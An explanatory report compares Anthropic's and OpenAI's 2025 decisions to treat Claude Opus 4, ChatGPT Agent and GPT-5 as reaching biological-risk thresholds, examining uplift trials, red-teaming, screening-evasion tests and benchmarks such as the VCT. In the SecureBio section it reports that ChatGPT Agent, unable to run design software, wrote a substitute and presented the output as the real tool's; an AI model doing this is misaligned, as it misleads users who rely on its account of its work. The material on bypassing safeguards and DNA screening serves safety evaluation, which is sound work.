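# Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 biological risk decisions compared with outside evidence

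## The two companies' thresholds and the three decisions of 2025

Large language models are AI systems that learn from enormous collections of text, including much of the published literature of biology, and use what they learn to answer questions and carry out tasks. The same abilities that help a student or a vaccine researcher could also help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop some of the most capable models, have each published a policy that sets the level of capability at which a model needs extra protection against such misuse. Anthropic first applied that protection to Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. OpenAI first applied its own to ChatGPT Agent on 17 July, and then to GPT-5 on 7 August.

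Neither company announced that its model had reached the relevant level. Anthropic wrote that it could not rule this out, and OpenAI wrote that it lacked definitive evidence and had chosen to be cautious. Outside evidence bears less directly on these claims than it would on a plain statement that a model is dangerous. For example, a study in which AI made little difference to beginners might suggest that a model has not reached the level but still be far from showing that it is safely below it.

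### Uplift, novices and tacit knowledge

The central idea in both policies is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the internet alone. A model gives no uplift if it only repeats what a search engine could quickly find, even if the answer looks alarming. A model's high score on a set of biology questions is only indirect evidence of uplift, because the test doesn't measure how well people perform with the model's help.

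Both companies worry most about uplift to novices, meaning people with little or no hands-on laboratory experience. The exact definition varies between documents. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, which would cover both a physics graduate who has never used a pipette and a biology graduate with a summer of laboratory work, even though the two would need quite different help.

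Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn by practice, such as recognising at a glance that a cell culture is unhealthy. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which reports the product's test results and safety measures, describes questions about such knowledge that the company wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Some had answers that a person could find only by tracking down a paper's authors or by knowing people in the field. Others, on troubleshooting, had answers familiar only to people who had tried the procedure themselves. If a lack of tacit knowledge is what stops most novices, a model with perfect textbook knowledge might give them little uplift unless it can also supply the know-how.

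### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. It groups the company's protections into AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards. The ASL-2 Standard was the baseline that all Anthropic's models met at the time, and the ASL-3 Standard is stricter. A model must move from ASL-2 to ASL-3 protections when it reaches a "capability threshold". The threshold that mattered in 2025 was CBRN-3, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them.

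Anthropic's measure, set out in an appendix, compares what potential attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes the attackers have funding, up to a year and no specialised expertise at the start. The company concedes in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice. It also admits it is unsure how to choose a specific threshold, and it keeps a confidential list of the capabilities that would concern it.

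The threshold's wording also varies within the document, from creating or obtaining weapons *and* deploying them in the main table to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them in the appendix. Under the appendix's wording, a model that greatly helped with any single stage would qualify, whereas under the table's it would have to help a person through every stage, including deployment. An outside experiment on one part of the laboratory work is therefore much more relevant to the appendix's version than to the table's.

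Once a model reaches CBRN-3, Anthropic must meet both halves of the ASL-3 Standard. The deployment half requires it to make the product robust against persistent attempts at misuse. The security half requires it to protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy, against theft by criminals, terrorist organisations and most other attackers, though not by states that single the company out. Anthropic must also check that the model does not need the stricter ASL-4 Standard, whose CBRN threshold concerns assistance to state weapons programmes, and notify a relevant part of the US government. If the protections are not ready, the company may use interim measures that give the same assurance. If it cannot do that, it must withdraw the model.

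Anthropic's policy is voluntary, and the company can rewrite it. Anthropic (2026) announced a third version in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect that July. The 2025 text governed the decision on Claude Opus 4.

### OpenAI's High level

The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical capability together and sets two levels, High and Critical. A model has High capability if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same people could have done without the model, and OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model has Critical capability if it can help experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process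 through connected equipment with no human involved.

OpenAI may not release a model rated High outside the company until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also have stronger security controls in place during development. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and recommends what to do, senior management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

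The two thresholds are similar. Both concern people with modest training, and both compare a model with a baseline from an earlier year, 2021 in one policy and 2023 in the other. Researchers running a trial in 2025 cannot easily limit their comparison group to the internet as it was in either year, so the trial will measure uplift over the 2025 internet, which is not quite what either policy specifies.

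Neither company defines its threshold with a number. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The word "significantly" in Anthropic's threshold is similarly vague. So two people could accept every figure in a careful trial and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

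### Ruling a model out

A test of one necessary skill can show that someone lacks a larger ability, but passing it is only weak evidence that they have it. For example, failing a French reading test shows that a person cannot cook a banquet from a French cookbook, but someone who passes may still cook badly.

Many tests of biological capability are more useful for ruling out danger than for proving it. A model that fails basic questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide a novice through that work, but answering them all does not mean it could, since the novice also needs materials, patience and manual skill. As models improve and pass more of these tests, the company running them can no longer use the results to argue that a model is safe, but it still has no proof that the model is dangerous.

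Anthropic wrote its policy with this situation in mind. It describes its evaluations as an early warning, which ought to go off before a model reaches a dangerous capability. The burden of proof then falls on the company. To keep a model at ASL-2, Anthropic has to make a positive case that the model is far enough below the threshold, and it lists what the case must contain:

- an account of the most likely and most serious routes to harm, with a compelling argument that it has left no substantial one untested;
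- tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills;
- a demonstration that researchers with an attacker's resources cannot draw useful results out of the model, even from a version without its safety training;
- an informal forecast of how far further training and better techniques might raise the results before the next round of testing.

If Anthropic cannot make that case, it commits to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, the company says there could be a substantial period in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but it still cannot rule out the risk to its satisfaction.

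The company adopted this approach in October 2024 to replace a set of tests fixed in advance, which it said could miss new risks or turn out stricter than the real threshold of concern. Another argument for the approach is that needless protections inconvenience some legitimate biologists and use some computing power, whereas missing protections could in the worst case contribute to an attack.

The rule's weakness is that "cannot rule out" describes the evidence as much as the model. A company could be unable to rule out the risk because its model has become more capable, or because its tests have become too easy to be informative. There is also no obvious way to reverse that judgment, because once a model scores well on every cheap test, only a slow and expensive study, such as a controlled trial with people in a laboratory, is likely to rule out the risk.

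OpenAI's framework has no equivalent rule. Its Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research, basing its view on what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The company promises to begin work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, before any formal finding. But the framework does not require OpenAI to treat an undecided model as High, so its precaution in July and August 2025 was voluntary, whereas Anthropic was obliged to apply its protections once it accepted that it could not make the case for ASL-2.

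### From Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5

Earlier in 2025, Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 3.7 at ASL-2 because it judged the model sufficiently far below the CBRN-3 threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Sonnet 3.7 had shown some improvement on proxy tasks, which stand in for parts of weapons work, and the pace of progress suggested that later models would soon approach or cross the threshold. After that launch, the company decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next, most advanced model "even if we had not yet determined that they were ...". It wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected to learn from running them.

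The plan to activate ASL-3 therefore came before the final verdict on Claude Opus 4's capabilities. This makes the decision harder to read as a simple report of test results, and it probably explains a small inconsistency in how Anthropic described its discretion. The policy requires the protections for any model that Anthropic cannot clear, but Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution".

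Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 says the company had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 has definitively passed" the threshold, could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks", and was applying the protections as a "precautionary, provisional action". It based this decision on better results than Sonnet 3.7's on CBRN-related tests and on reports from outside testers that the model behaved differently in kind from earlier ones. Anthropic still considered its tests good enough to rule out any need for ASL-4 and to keep Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, at ASL-2. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from the research institute Epoch AI, examines whether the same tests supported the decision on Opus 4.

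OpenAI gave notice before it acted. It had written in its April framework that its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks, even without safeguards. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June, OpenAI still placed o3, its leading reasoning model, below High but expected "upcoming AI models" to reach that level. It acknowledged that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people might come to make biological weapons and could not definitively predict real misuse. It also refused to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of needing "near perfection", with human reviewers quickly catching any harmful use that automated detection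 missed.

A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. The company decided to "treat this launch as High capability" while stating that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. The new system improved only incrementally on earlier models, but those models were already "on the cusp" of High. OpenAI wrote that a series of seemingly minor steps can together take a model over the threshold, but did not write that they had done so.

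OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, dated 7 August 2025, repeats the disclaimer almost word for word. GPT-5 is a set of models behind a router that picks one for each question. OpenAI applied the High label to gpt-5-thinking, the slower model that reasons at length before it answers, and described this as the same precautionary approach it had taken with ChatGPT Agent.

Both companies declined to say that a model was above its threshold. Anthropic added that it could not show that Claude Opus 4 was below, and an outsider can test that statement by asking whether the evidence of mid-2025 would have been enough to show it. OpenAI's statement is harder to test, because a lack of definitive evidence is compatible with almost any probability that the model qualifies. Only the remark about the cusp indicates that the company thought the probability considerable.

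### The protections

Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 with classifiers, separate language models that read the main model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful material. At first these covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company added slower monitoring after the fact, rewards for outsiders who report general methods of defeating the safeguards, and exemptions for organisations it has vetted. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, including requiring a second person to approve access to the model's weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

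For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed, actionable advice on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then judges whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI tuned these monitors to catch as much dangerous material as possible, and accepts that they will sometimes block harmless work. The company can also ban accounts and, in extreme cases, notify the police. Both companies left themselves room to adjust, and Anthropic wrote that it may remove the ASL-3 protections from Claude Opus 4 if further testing shows that the model has not passed the threshold.

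## What the companies' own tests had shown

Most of the public evidence behind the three decisions is in the companies' own system cards. In the card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from harder rule-in tests. A model that passes a rule-in test probably has the dangerous capability. Anthropic relied mainly on rule-out tests because rule-in tests usually need human participants and take far more work.

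Anthropic tested several versions of the model saved at different points in training. Some were "helpful-only" versions, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests and so better show what the model can do. Anthropic's chief executive and board received the scores from every version. The public card mostly gives the released version's scores, so the decision-makers may have seen higher scores than the public has.

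### The acquisition planning trial

One test measured what people could do with the model's help, which is the concern of the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic recruited participants through two contracting firms, SepalAI and Mercor, and tested them in groups of 8 to 10. They had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and did no laboratory work. The control group had only basic internet resources. Two other groups also had a version of Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed rubric that covered the key steps.

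The control group averaged 25% (±13), the Sonnet 4 group 42% (±11) and the Opus 4 group 63% (±13). Anthropic calls the ratio of a model group's score to the control group's "total uplift", which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every participant made critical errors, but Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) adds that people using the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer than the control group.

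Anthropic had already set two limits. A ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk, and a ratio of 2.8 or less would mean acceptable risk. Taken literally, these limits put Opus 4's result in the acceptable range.

With groups this small, however, the ratio is imprecise. Anthropic does not define its plus-or-minus figures. If they are standard deviations, a rough 95% confidence interval for the Opus 4 ratio, assuming nine people in each group, is about 1.7 to 3.6. If they are 95% confidence intervals, it is about 1.4 to 4.4. Both ranges include 2.8 and stay below 5.

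A change in the grading rubric can also apparently move the ratio by more than the 0.27 that separated Opus 4 from the limit. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 3.7 reported a ratio of about 2.1 from similar trials with its own staff and with outside participants. Under a rubric that Deloitte later updated, the figure was 1.53.

Anthropic's human uplift trial had weaknesses, but few developers had anything comparable. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, compared seven AI companies and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

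### Five times 25%

The upper limit, a ratio of 5, may have been impossible to reach. If the control group scores 25%, the group with the model would have to score 125%. If scores can't exceed 100%, the highest possible ratio is 4. Epoch AI pointed this out three weeks after the release. It noted that the limit could make sense if the rubric allowed scores above 100%, but Anthropic had not published the range. With the same control score, the lower limit of 2.8 requires a score of 70%, only seven points more than the Opus 4 group scored.

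In the card, Anthropic also gives the upper limit in a second form, as a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, and does not define the term. The natural reading is the difference between the two scores. But 25% plus 80 percentage points is 105%, which is also out of reach. Epoch AI suggests a different formula:

raw uplift = (score with the model − control score) ÷ score with the model

When the score with the model is five times the control score, this formula gives (5 − 1) ÷ 5, or exactly 0.8. The match makes the formula plausible, but it also means that a raw uplift of 0.8 is the same as the fivefold limit and still requires a score of 125%.

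The most likely explanation is in the earlier card for Sonnet 3.7, where Anthropic wrote that its threat analysis had produced the limits of 5 and 2.8 for a "real-world" uplift trial, and that it had adopted similar limits for the written exercise. In a trial of practical work, beginners working without a model might rarely succeed. If 4% of them completed a task alone and 20% completed it with a model, the ratio would be 5, which would not be odd. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic repeated the numbers and mentioned that written trials are weaker stand-ins for real scenarios, but no longer said that the numbers came from an analysis of real-world trials.

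A rubric that gives partial credit produces a much higher control score, which leaves less room for the ratio to grow. The score also doesn't measure a plan's chance of success. A plan that earns 25% of the marks may have no chance of working, because one fatal error could ruin it. Anthropic therefore applied a limit meant for the chance of success to a rubric score.

Anthropic calls this choice conservative. A written plan skips the difficulties of obtaining materials, handling them and persisting for months, so a model probably helps more on paper than in practice, and holding the paper result to the real-world limit is therefore strict. This is a reasonable argument for the lower limit but not for the upper one. With a control score of 25% and a maximum of 100%, the trial could leave Anthropic unable to clear a model but could never meet the company's criterion for significant additional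 risk.

The Sonnet 3.7 card also contains two thresholds that suit a written exercise better. Before that trial, Anthropic had committed in writing to treat an average score of 80% in the group with the model as a sign of ASL-3 capability. It interpreted a score below 50% as meaning that several key steps were wrong. Opus 4's 63% falls between these thresholds, neither of which appears in the description of the Opus 4 trial. The unexplained "raw uplift ≥ 0.8" might be a garbled version of the 80% threshold, but this is a guess.

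### Red-teaming and tests of the model alone

Deloitte staff with experience in biosecurity also spent three days red-teaming Claude, or questioning it as an attacker might. They used both the normal model and a helpful-only version. Anthropic asked for a written judgement on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase the risk, and set no numerical threshold. Anthropic reports that the testers noted "substantially increased risk in certain parts" of the process of acquiring a weapon for Opus 4. For Sonnet 4 they noted some improvement, but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped "many actors". For Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had written that such errors would have prevented success, without limiting the claim to "many actors".

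In the other ASL-3 tests the model worked alone, and each test had its own threshold:

| Test | Threshold | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 83%, above the upper mark |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | Same marks | 72%, between the marks |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it, as Sonnet 3.7 already was |
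| Questions on biological weapons | Expert level or better on 27 of 33 questions | Better than experts on 17 |
| Evasion of DNA-order screening | At least one design that both works and passes several screening methods | No complete success |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

The long-form tasks, which Anthropic developed with Deloitte, the contractor Signature Science and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, require a model to work through a series of planning and design steps. On task 1, Opus 4 passed Anthropic's threshold for ruling in ASL-3 capability. It did not do so on any other ASL-3 test that had a separate rule-in threshold. Anthropic wrote that the results increased its concern, but it did not treat them as decisive.

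One reason for caution is that 83% is the best of five attempts. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in discussing a creative biology test, where Opus 4 averaged 45% but reached 81% when credited with the best of 30 answers to each question. The company preferred the average because an attacker would not know which answer was right. The same objection applies, less strongly, to the best of five. The improvement over Sonnet 3.7 also came mainly from the computer-based design part of the tasks and much less from the part on laboratory protocols.

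The VCT, SecureBio's benchmark on troubleshooting virology lab work, could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts. Anthropic called the test saturated, meaning that models had become too good for it to be informative. Epoch AI thinks that description was probably a mistake, since the highest score at the time was 43.8%, by OpenAI's o3, leaving plenty of room for improvement. Models had already passed Anthropic's threshold, but the test could still show which of two models was better.

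The clearest result in the other direction came from the questions on biological weapons, where Opus 4 scored 17, well short of the 27 required and no better than earlier models. But human experts had graded the answers by hand, and Anthropic considered the scores unreliable. It reported Sonnet 3.7's score as 17 in that model's own card and 18 in the later one. On LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of skills for biological research, Opus 4 fell short only at interpreting figures. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic had already written in the Sonnet 3.7 card that the benchmark was no longer valid for ruling out ASL-3.

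Separate tests measured Opus 4 against the stricter ASL-4 threshold. It did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on the creative biology questions, and it scored clearly below the cutoff for ruling the capability out on four of six computational biology tasks. An outside expert who questioned it for two days concluded that it was unlikely to help specialists to a worrying degree. Its progress on the longer acquisition tasks was therefore not part of a large general advance in biology.

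### From 2.53 to "cannot rule out"

Anthropic did not apply these thresholds mechanically, and doing so would have produced odd decisions. It put Opus 4 under ASL-3, although the model's ratio of 2.53 was below 2.8 and the planning trial alone would have cleared it. It kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, although the model scored 55% and 63.5% on the long-form virology tasks, where a score below 50% was needed to rule out ASL-3.

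Anthropic wrote that Opus 4's trial result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3", which fits a policy that requires a model to fall below the threshold by a sufficient margin. The company does not say how large that margin must be. It had judged Sonnet 3.7 "sufficiently far away" with a ratio of about 2.1, and Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, so any dividing line was somewhere between the two, though the ratios came from different versions of the rubric.

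Anthropic emphasised that Sonnet 4 remained below the 80% mark for ruling ASL-3 in. The policy sets a harder test, because a model can score below that mark and still be above the one for ruling ASL-3 out. Anthropic had better arguments in Sonnet 4's ratio of 1.70, which was far from the limit, and in the finding by Deloitte's red-teamers that the model was similar to Sonnet 3.7. However, participants in the planning trial had used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one, and Anthropic said it would do more testing.

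Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 is easier to defend than the explanation it gave. A trial with about nine people per group could not distinguish a ratio of 2.5 from one of 3, so a company that has to make a positive case for safety could not rely on it. The red-teamers' report and the long-form tasks made that case even harder to make. Anthropic had already said in the Sonnet 3.7 card that there was a "substantial probability" its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards.

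### ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI set no comparable limits for ChatGPT Agent. It compared the system with human experts and with o3, which it had released in April and placed below High, usually testing a helpful-only version that could browse the web. On most of the written tests, OpenAI found little change:

- On 108 questions about how to fix a faulty laboratory protocol, ChatGPT Agent scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model but lower than the median of 19 scientists with doctorates, which was 42%.
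- On the tacit-knowledge questions written with Gryphon Scientific, it beat the 63% that marked the 80th percentile of experts but did not beat 80%, the experts' consensus score.
- On 350 virology questions from SecureBio, it did no better than previous models. All of them, including the older GPT-4o, had beaten the human average of 40% on this easier, single-answer version of the test.

Browsing makes these scores harder to interpret, because a model that finds an answer online has not shown that it can work the problem out. OpenAI had earlier published a score of 43% for o3 on the protocol questions, just above the median expert. After the company did more to remove answers found online, o3's score fell and no model beat the experts. An answer from the web is as useful to an attacker as one the model worked out, so a "contaminated" score may still be a fair measure of help even if it measures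 reasoning poorly. Uplift depends on whether the person could have found the same answer alone.

Outside testers found more to worry about. Eight members of SecureBio's AI group tried the helpful-only version and concluded that it was about as good as o3 overall, but better at tasks that required finding and combining several sources. They thought this gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious user. On ten very hard questions that required searching the literature, it answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison shows that the new system could do some things o3 could not, but is weak evidence of how much better it was overall.

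Other parts of SecureBio's assessment were less alarming. ChatGPT Agent failed the hard VCT questions that o3 had also failed. In one task it could not run some biological design software, so it wrote a substitute and presented the output as the real tool's. It scored lower than o3 on two other benchmarks, but those scores probably understate its ability, because the product had apparently changed during testing and begun to answer after only a few seconds of reasoning.

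OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It performed roughly at a specialist's level on knowledge questions but was weaker on tasks that required it to use tools. The experts expected it to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most, because they already have laboratory experience and the judgement to spot mistakes. An undergraduate would still need practical skills, and the model's errors could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars.

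This last judgement is relevant to OpenAI's definition of High, which concerns novices, because the experts saw the largest gains among people with more training. They also warned that the real threat was a resourceful, persistent novice, and a few hours with a chatbot cannot show how such a person would fare. In a separate exercise, specialists from Signature Science found no significant help with designing new threats, a capability covered by OpenAI's higher Critical level.

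### OpenAI's quizzes for novices

The ChatGPT Agent card does contain a study with novices, but the study was meant to test the product's safeguards. A contractor recruited people with backgrounds in science and engineering outside biology. They spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT Agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes. They could use search engines and other ordinary resources in both quizzes, but ChatGPT Agent in only one. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions about producing a particular biological agent or toxin.

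On one topic, the average rose from 44.7% without ChatGPT Agent to 50.5% with it. On the other, it fell slightly, from 37.8% to 36.9%. Each average was based on 33 to 48 people.

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it set at 0.6 standard deviations, or roughly 14 to 16 percentage points on these quizzes. It then tested whether the improvement was larger than that and reported p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Because the test compared the improvement with 0.6 standard deviations rather than with zero, as most studies do, these high p-values mean that the results fell well short of a large effect. The data are therefore fairly good evidence against an improvement that large, but much weaker evidence against a smaller one. For the first topic, the published confidence intervals are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15.

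The study is a poor test of the High threshold for two reasons. An hour is very little time for a novice to benefit from a system built for long tasks. More importantly, the participants used a pre-release version of the ordinary product, whereas Anthropic had given its participants a model without safeguards. If the safeguards worked, people would have gained little however capable the underlying model was. OpenAI itself uses the result as evidence that novices could not extract much dangerous information from the finished product. Comparing the two companies' figures therefore does not show that Claude helped novices and ChatGPT Agent did not.

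### GPT-5

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI gave a different reason for caution. It wrote that gpt-5-thinking "remains on the cusp" of High capability and that the company was treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable.

The test results fit that description. ChatGPT Agent was still the best of OpenAI's models on the protocol questions, and o3 was the best on the tacit-knowledge questions. OpenAI had added a test called TroubleshootingBench, with 156 questions based on procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online. gpt-5-thinking did best on this test, one percentage point ahead of o3.

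SecureBio ran its own benchmarks ten times on each model and found the same pattern:

| SecureBio benchmark | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | not given |

SecureBio also compared helpful-only versions of GPT-5 and o3 on longer tasks. The two models were almost level at designing DNA fragments, and GPT-5 did somewhat better when the designs also had to get past screening. GPT-5 scored 0.15 at programming a laboratory robot, while o3 and the human testers both scored 0.22. SecureBio's manual red-teaming again found the two models broadly similar. The released version of GPT-5 refused all the longer tasks, which is evidence about its safeguards, not its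 ability.

These results are hard to explain if OpenAI classified models by capability alone. It had released o3 without treating it as High, but it treated GPT-5 as High even though GPT-5 only matched o3 in biology. The two models probably belonged on the same side of the threshold. The change was easier to justify for ChatGPT Agent, which had better research skills. OpenAI's explanation about readiness accounts for the GPT-5 decision better than any score in the system card.

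### The two bodies of evidence compared

Anthropic had stronger evidence than OpenAI that the risk had changed. Participants in its trial wrote much better plans with Opus 4 than with the internet alone, the model passed a threshold set in advance for concluding that it had a capability, and outside red-teamers saw a substantial increase in risk. For ChatGPT Agent, the main evidence of change was the opinion of SecureBio's testers and the invited experts, supported by results on a handful of questions. OpenAI published no trial in which novices used either of its two new models without safeguards, so there is no OpenAI figure to compare with Anthropic's 2.53.

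Both companies had similar evidence that their models had not crossed the risk thresholds. Experts kept finding serious mistakes in the models' advice, several scores had hardly changed from the previous model's, and neither system card included results from novices working in a laboratory. Anthropic had run one laboratory pilot in 2024, with eight people and an earlier Claude model, and later reported that it had found no sign of uplift.

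The outside testing was less independent than it might appear from the number of organisations involved. Deloitte graded Anthropic's planning trial, did the red-teaming, wrote the questions on biological weapons and helped build the long-form tasks. If its staff misjudged which steps matter most to an attacker, the error could affect all four results. SecureBio supplied tests to both companies, which allows a rough comparison. On a long-form virology design test, o3 and GPT-5 scored 0.830 and 0.825, close to the 0.83 with which Opus 4 passed Anthropic's upper threshold. Neither company makes clear whether this was the same test Anthropic used. If it was, o3 had matched a result that Anthropic counted towards ASL-3, but OpenAI had not rated o3 High.

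Both companies withheld information that would help outsiders check their reasoning. Anthropic did not publish the rubric for the planning trial, some of its thresholds and results, or the probabilistic model it uses to estimate real-world uplift from test scores, although it shared its complete assessment with its outside testing partners. OpenAI reported that two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, had evaluated GPT-5's biological and chemical capabilities, but the only biology findings it published from them were about the safeguards. Epoch AI accepts that some details could help an attacker, but doubts that this explains the omission of harmless ones, such as the range of possible scores in Anthropic's trial.

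## Benchmark tests built outside the companies

Outsiders can give every company's models the same benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a computer can mark, and compare the scores between companies and over time. They cannot rerun Anthropic's planning trial, because they have neither its rubric nor a version of the model without safeguards. When Epoch AI counted the biological tests in developers' published reports, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common benchmarks were the VCT, LAB-Bench and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), none of which Anthropic or OpenAI built.

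### The Virology Capabilities Test

Jasper Götting of SecureBio and colleagues published the VCT in April 2025. SecureBio developed it with the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and academics in the United States and Brazil. Virologists with doctorates wrote and checked its 322 questions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*. The AI company xAI says, in a policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that the test had dozens of contributors.

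In Chow's *TIME* article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, SecureBio researcher Seth Donoughe says that in a typical question, a scientist growing a certain virus in a certain type of cell describes the conditions and what has gone wrong, then asks for the most likely problem. The questions cover methods that have both peaceful and harmful uses, but leave out overtly hazardous material and general molecular biology. Many include an image.

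The writers tried to make the questions "Google-proof" by choosing problems whose answers depend on laboratory experience and do not appear in papers or on websites. SecureBio also kept the questions and answers private so that models would not memorize them in training. LAB-Bench, by contrast, is public, and a few participants in a later study found some of its questions online in full.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also describes the format. Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the person or model must pick out all the true ones and no others, with no partial credit. Random guessing would succeed once in 16 attempts with 4 statements and once in 1,024 with 10.

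The test's developers set a human baseline by giving virologists questions that were new to them but within their areas of expertise. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. On questions matched to each virologist's specialties, o3 outscored 94% of the virologists.

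The all-or-nothing marking makes these percentages easy to misread, because a moderate improvement on individual statements can double the score. If a question has five statements and someone judges each one correctly 74% of the time, they will get the whole question right about 22% of the time, like the average expert, assuming the judgements are independent. Someone who judges each statement correctly 85% of the time will score about 44%, like o3.

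Virologists got about four out of five VCT questions wrong, but they do not fail that often in their own laboratories, where they can ask a colleague or repeat an experiment. The VCT compares people and models fairly, under the same rules, but neither score is a success rate for practical work.

### LAB-Bench and WMDP

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model would make a useful research assistant. Its multiple-choice questions cover finding facts in the literature, reading figures and tables, searching databases, working with DNA sequences and correcting laboratory protocols. To make the protocol questions, FutureHouse inserted errors into published procedures. Epoch AI doubts that these errors resemble real ones, and points out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

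WMDP is further from laboratory work. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released 4,157 four-choice questions in *The WMDP Benchmark*, covering biology (1,273 questions), chemistry and computer security. They wanted a public measure of hazardous knowledge and a way to test "unlearning", which means removing such knowledge from a trained model. A public list of dangerous facts would help attackers, so they wrote questions about related knowledge and removed any that experts considered sensitive.

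To check whether the public questions could stand in for more sensitive ones, Li and colleagues kept 122 of the sensitive biology questions private and tested two models on them, before and after unlearning. The models' accuracy was similar on the private and public questions, which is good evidence that WMDP tracks more dangerous knowledge of the same kind. It is not evidence of uplift, though. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a low-skilled person could easily find much of the material on some of the more sensitive topics through routine online searches.

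The VCT is closer than the other two tests to the threat that both companies' policies describe. A novice with a correct protocol and an internet connection is most likely to need help when the procedure fails for no obvious reason, and VCT questions start from such a failure. Epoch AI considers the VCT substantially more informative than the other two for this reason, but is wary of inferring uplift from any multiple-choice-style test.

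The other two benchmarks were also quicker to stop separating good models from better ones. In the study by Li and colleagues, Zephyr-7B, a small model that anyone could download, already scored 65.5% on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing would give 25%. A larger open model, Yi-34B, scored 76.3%, which left the much stronger models that followed little room to score higher.

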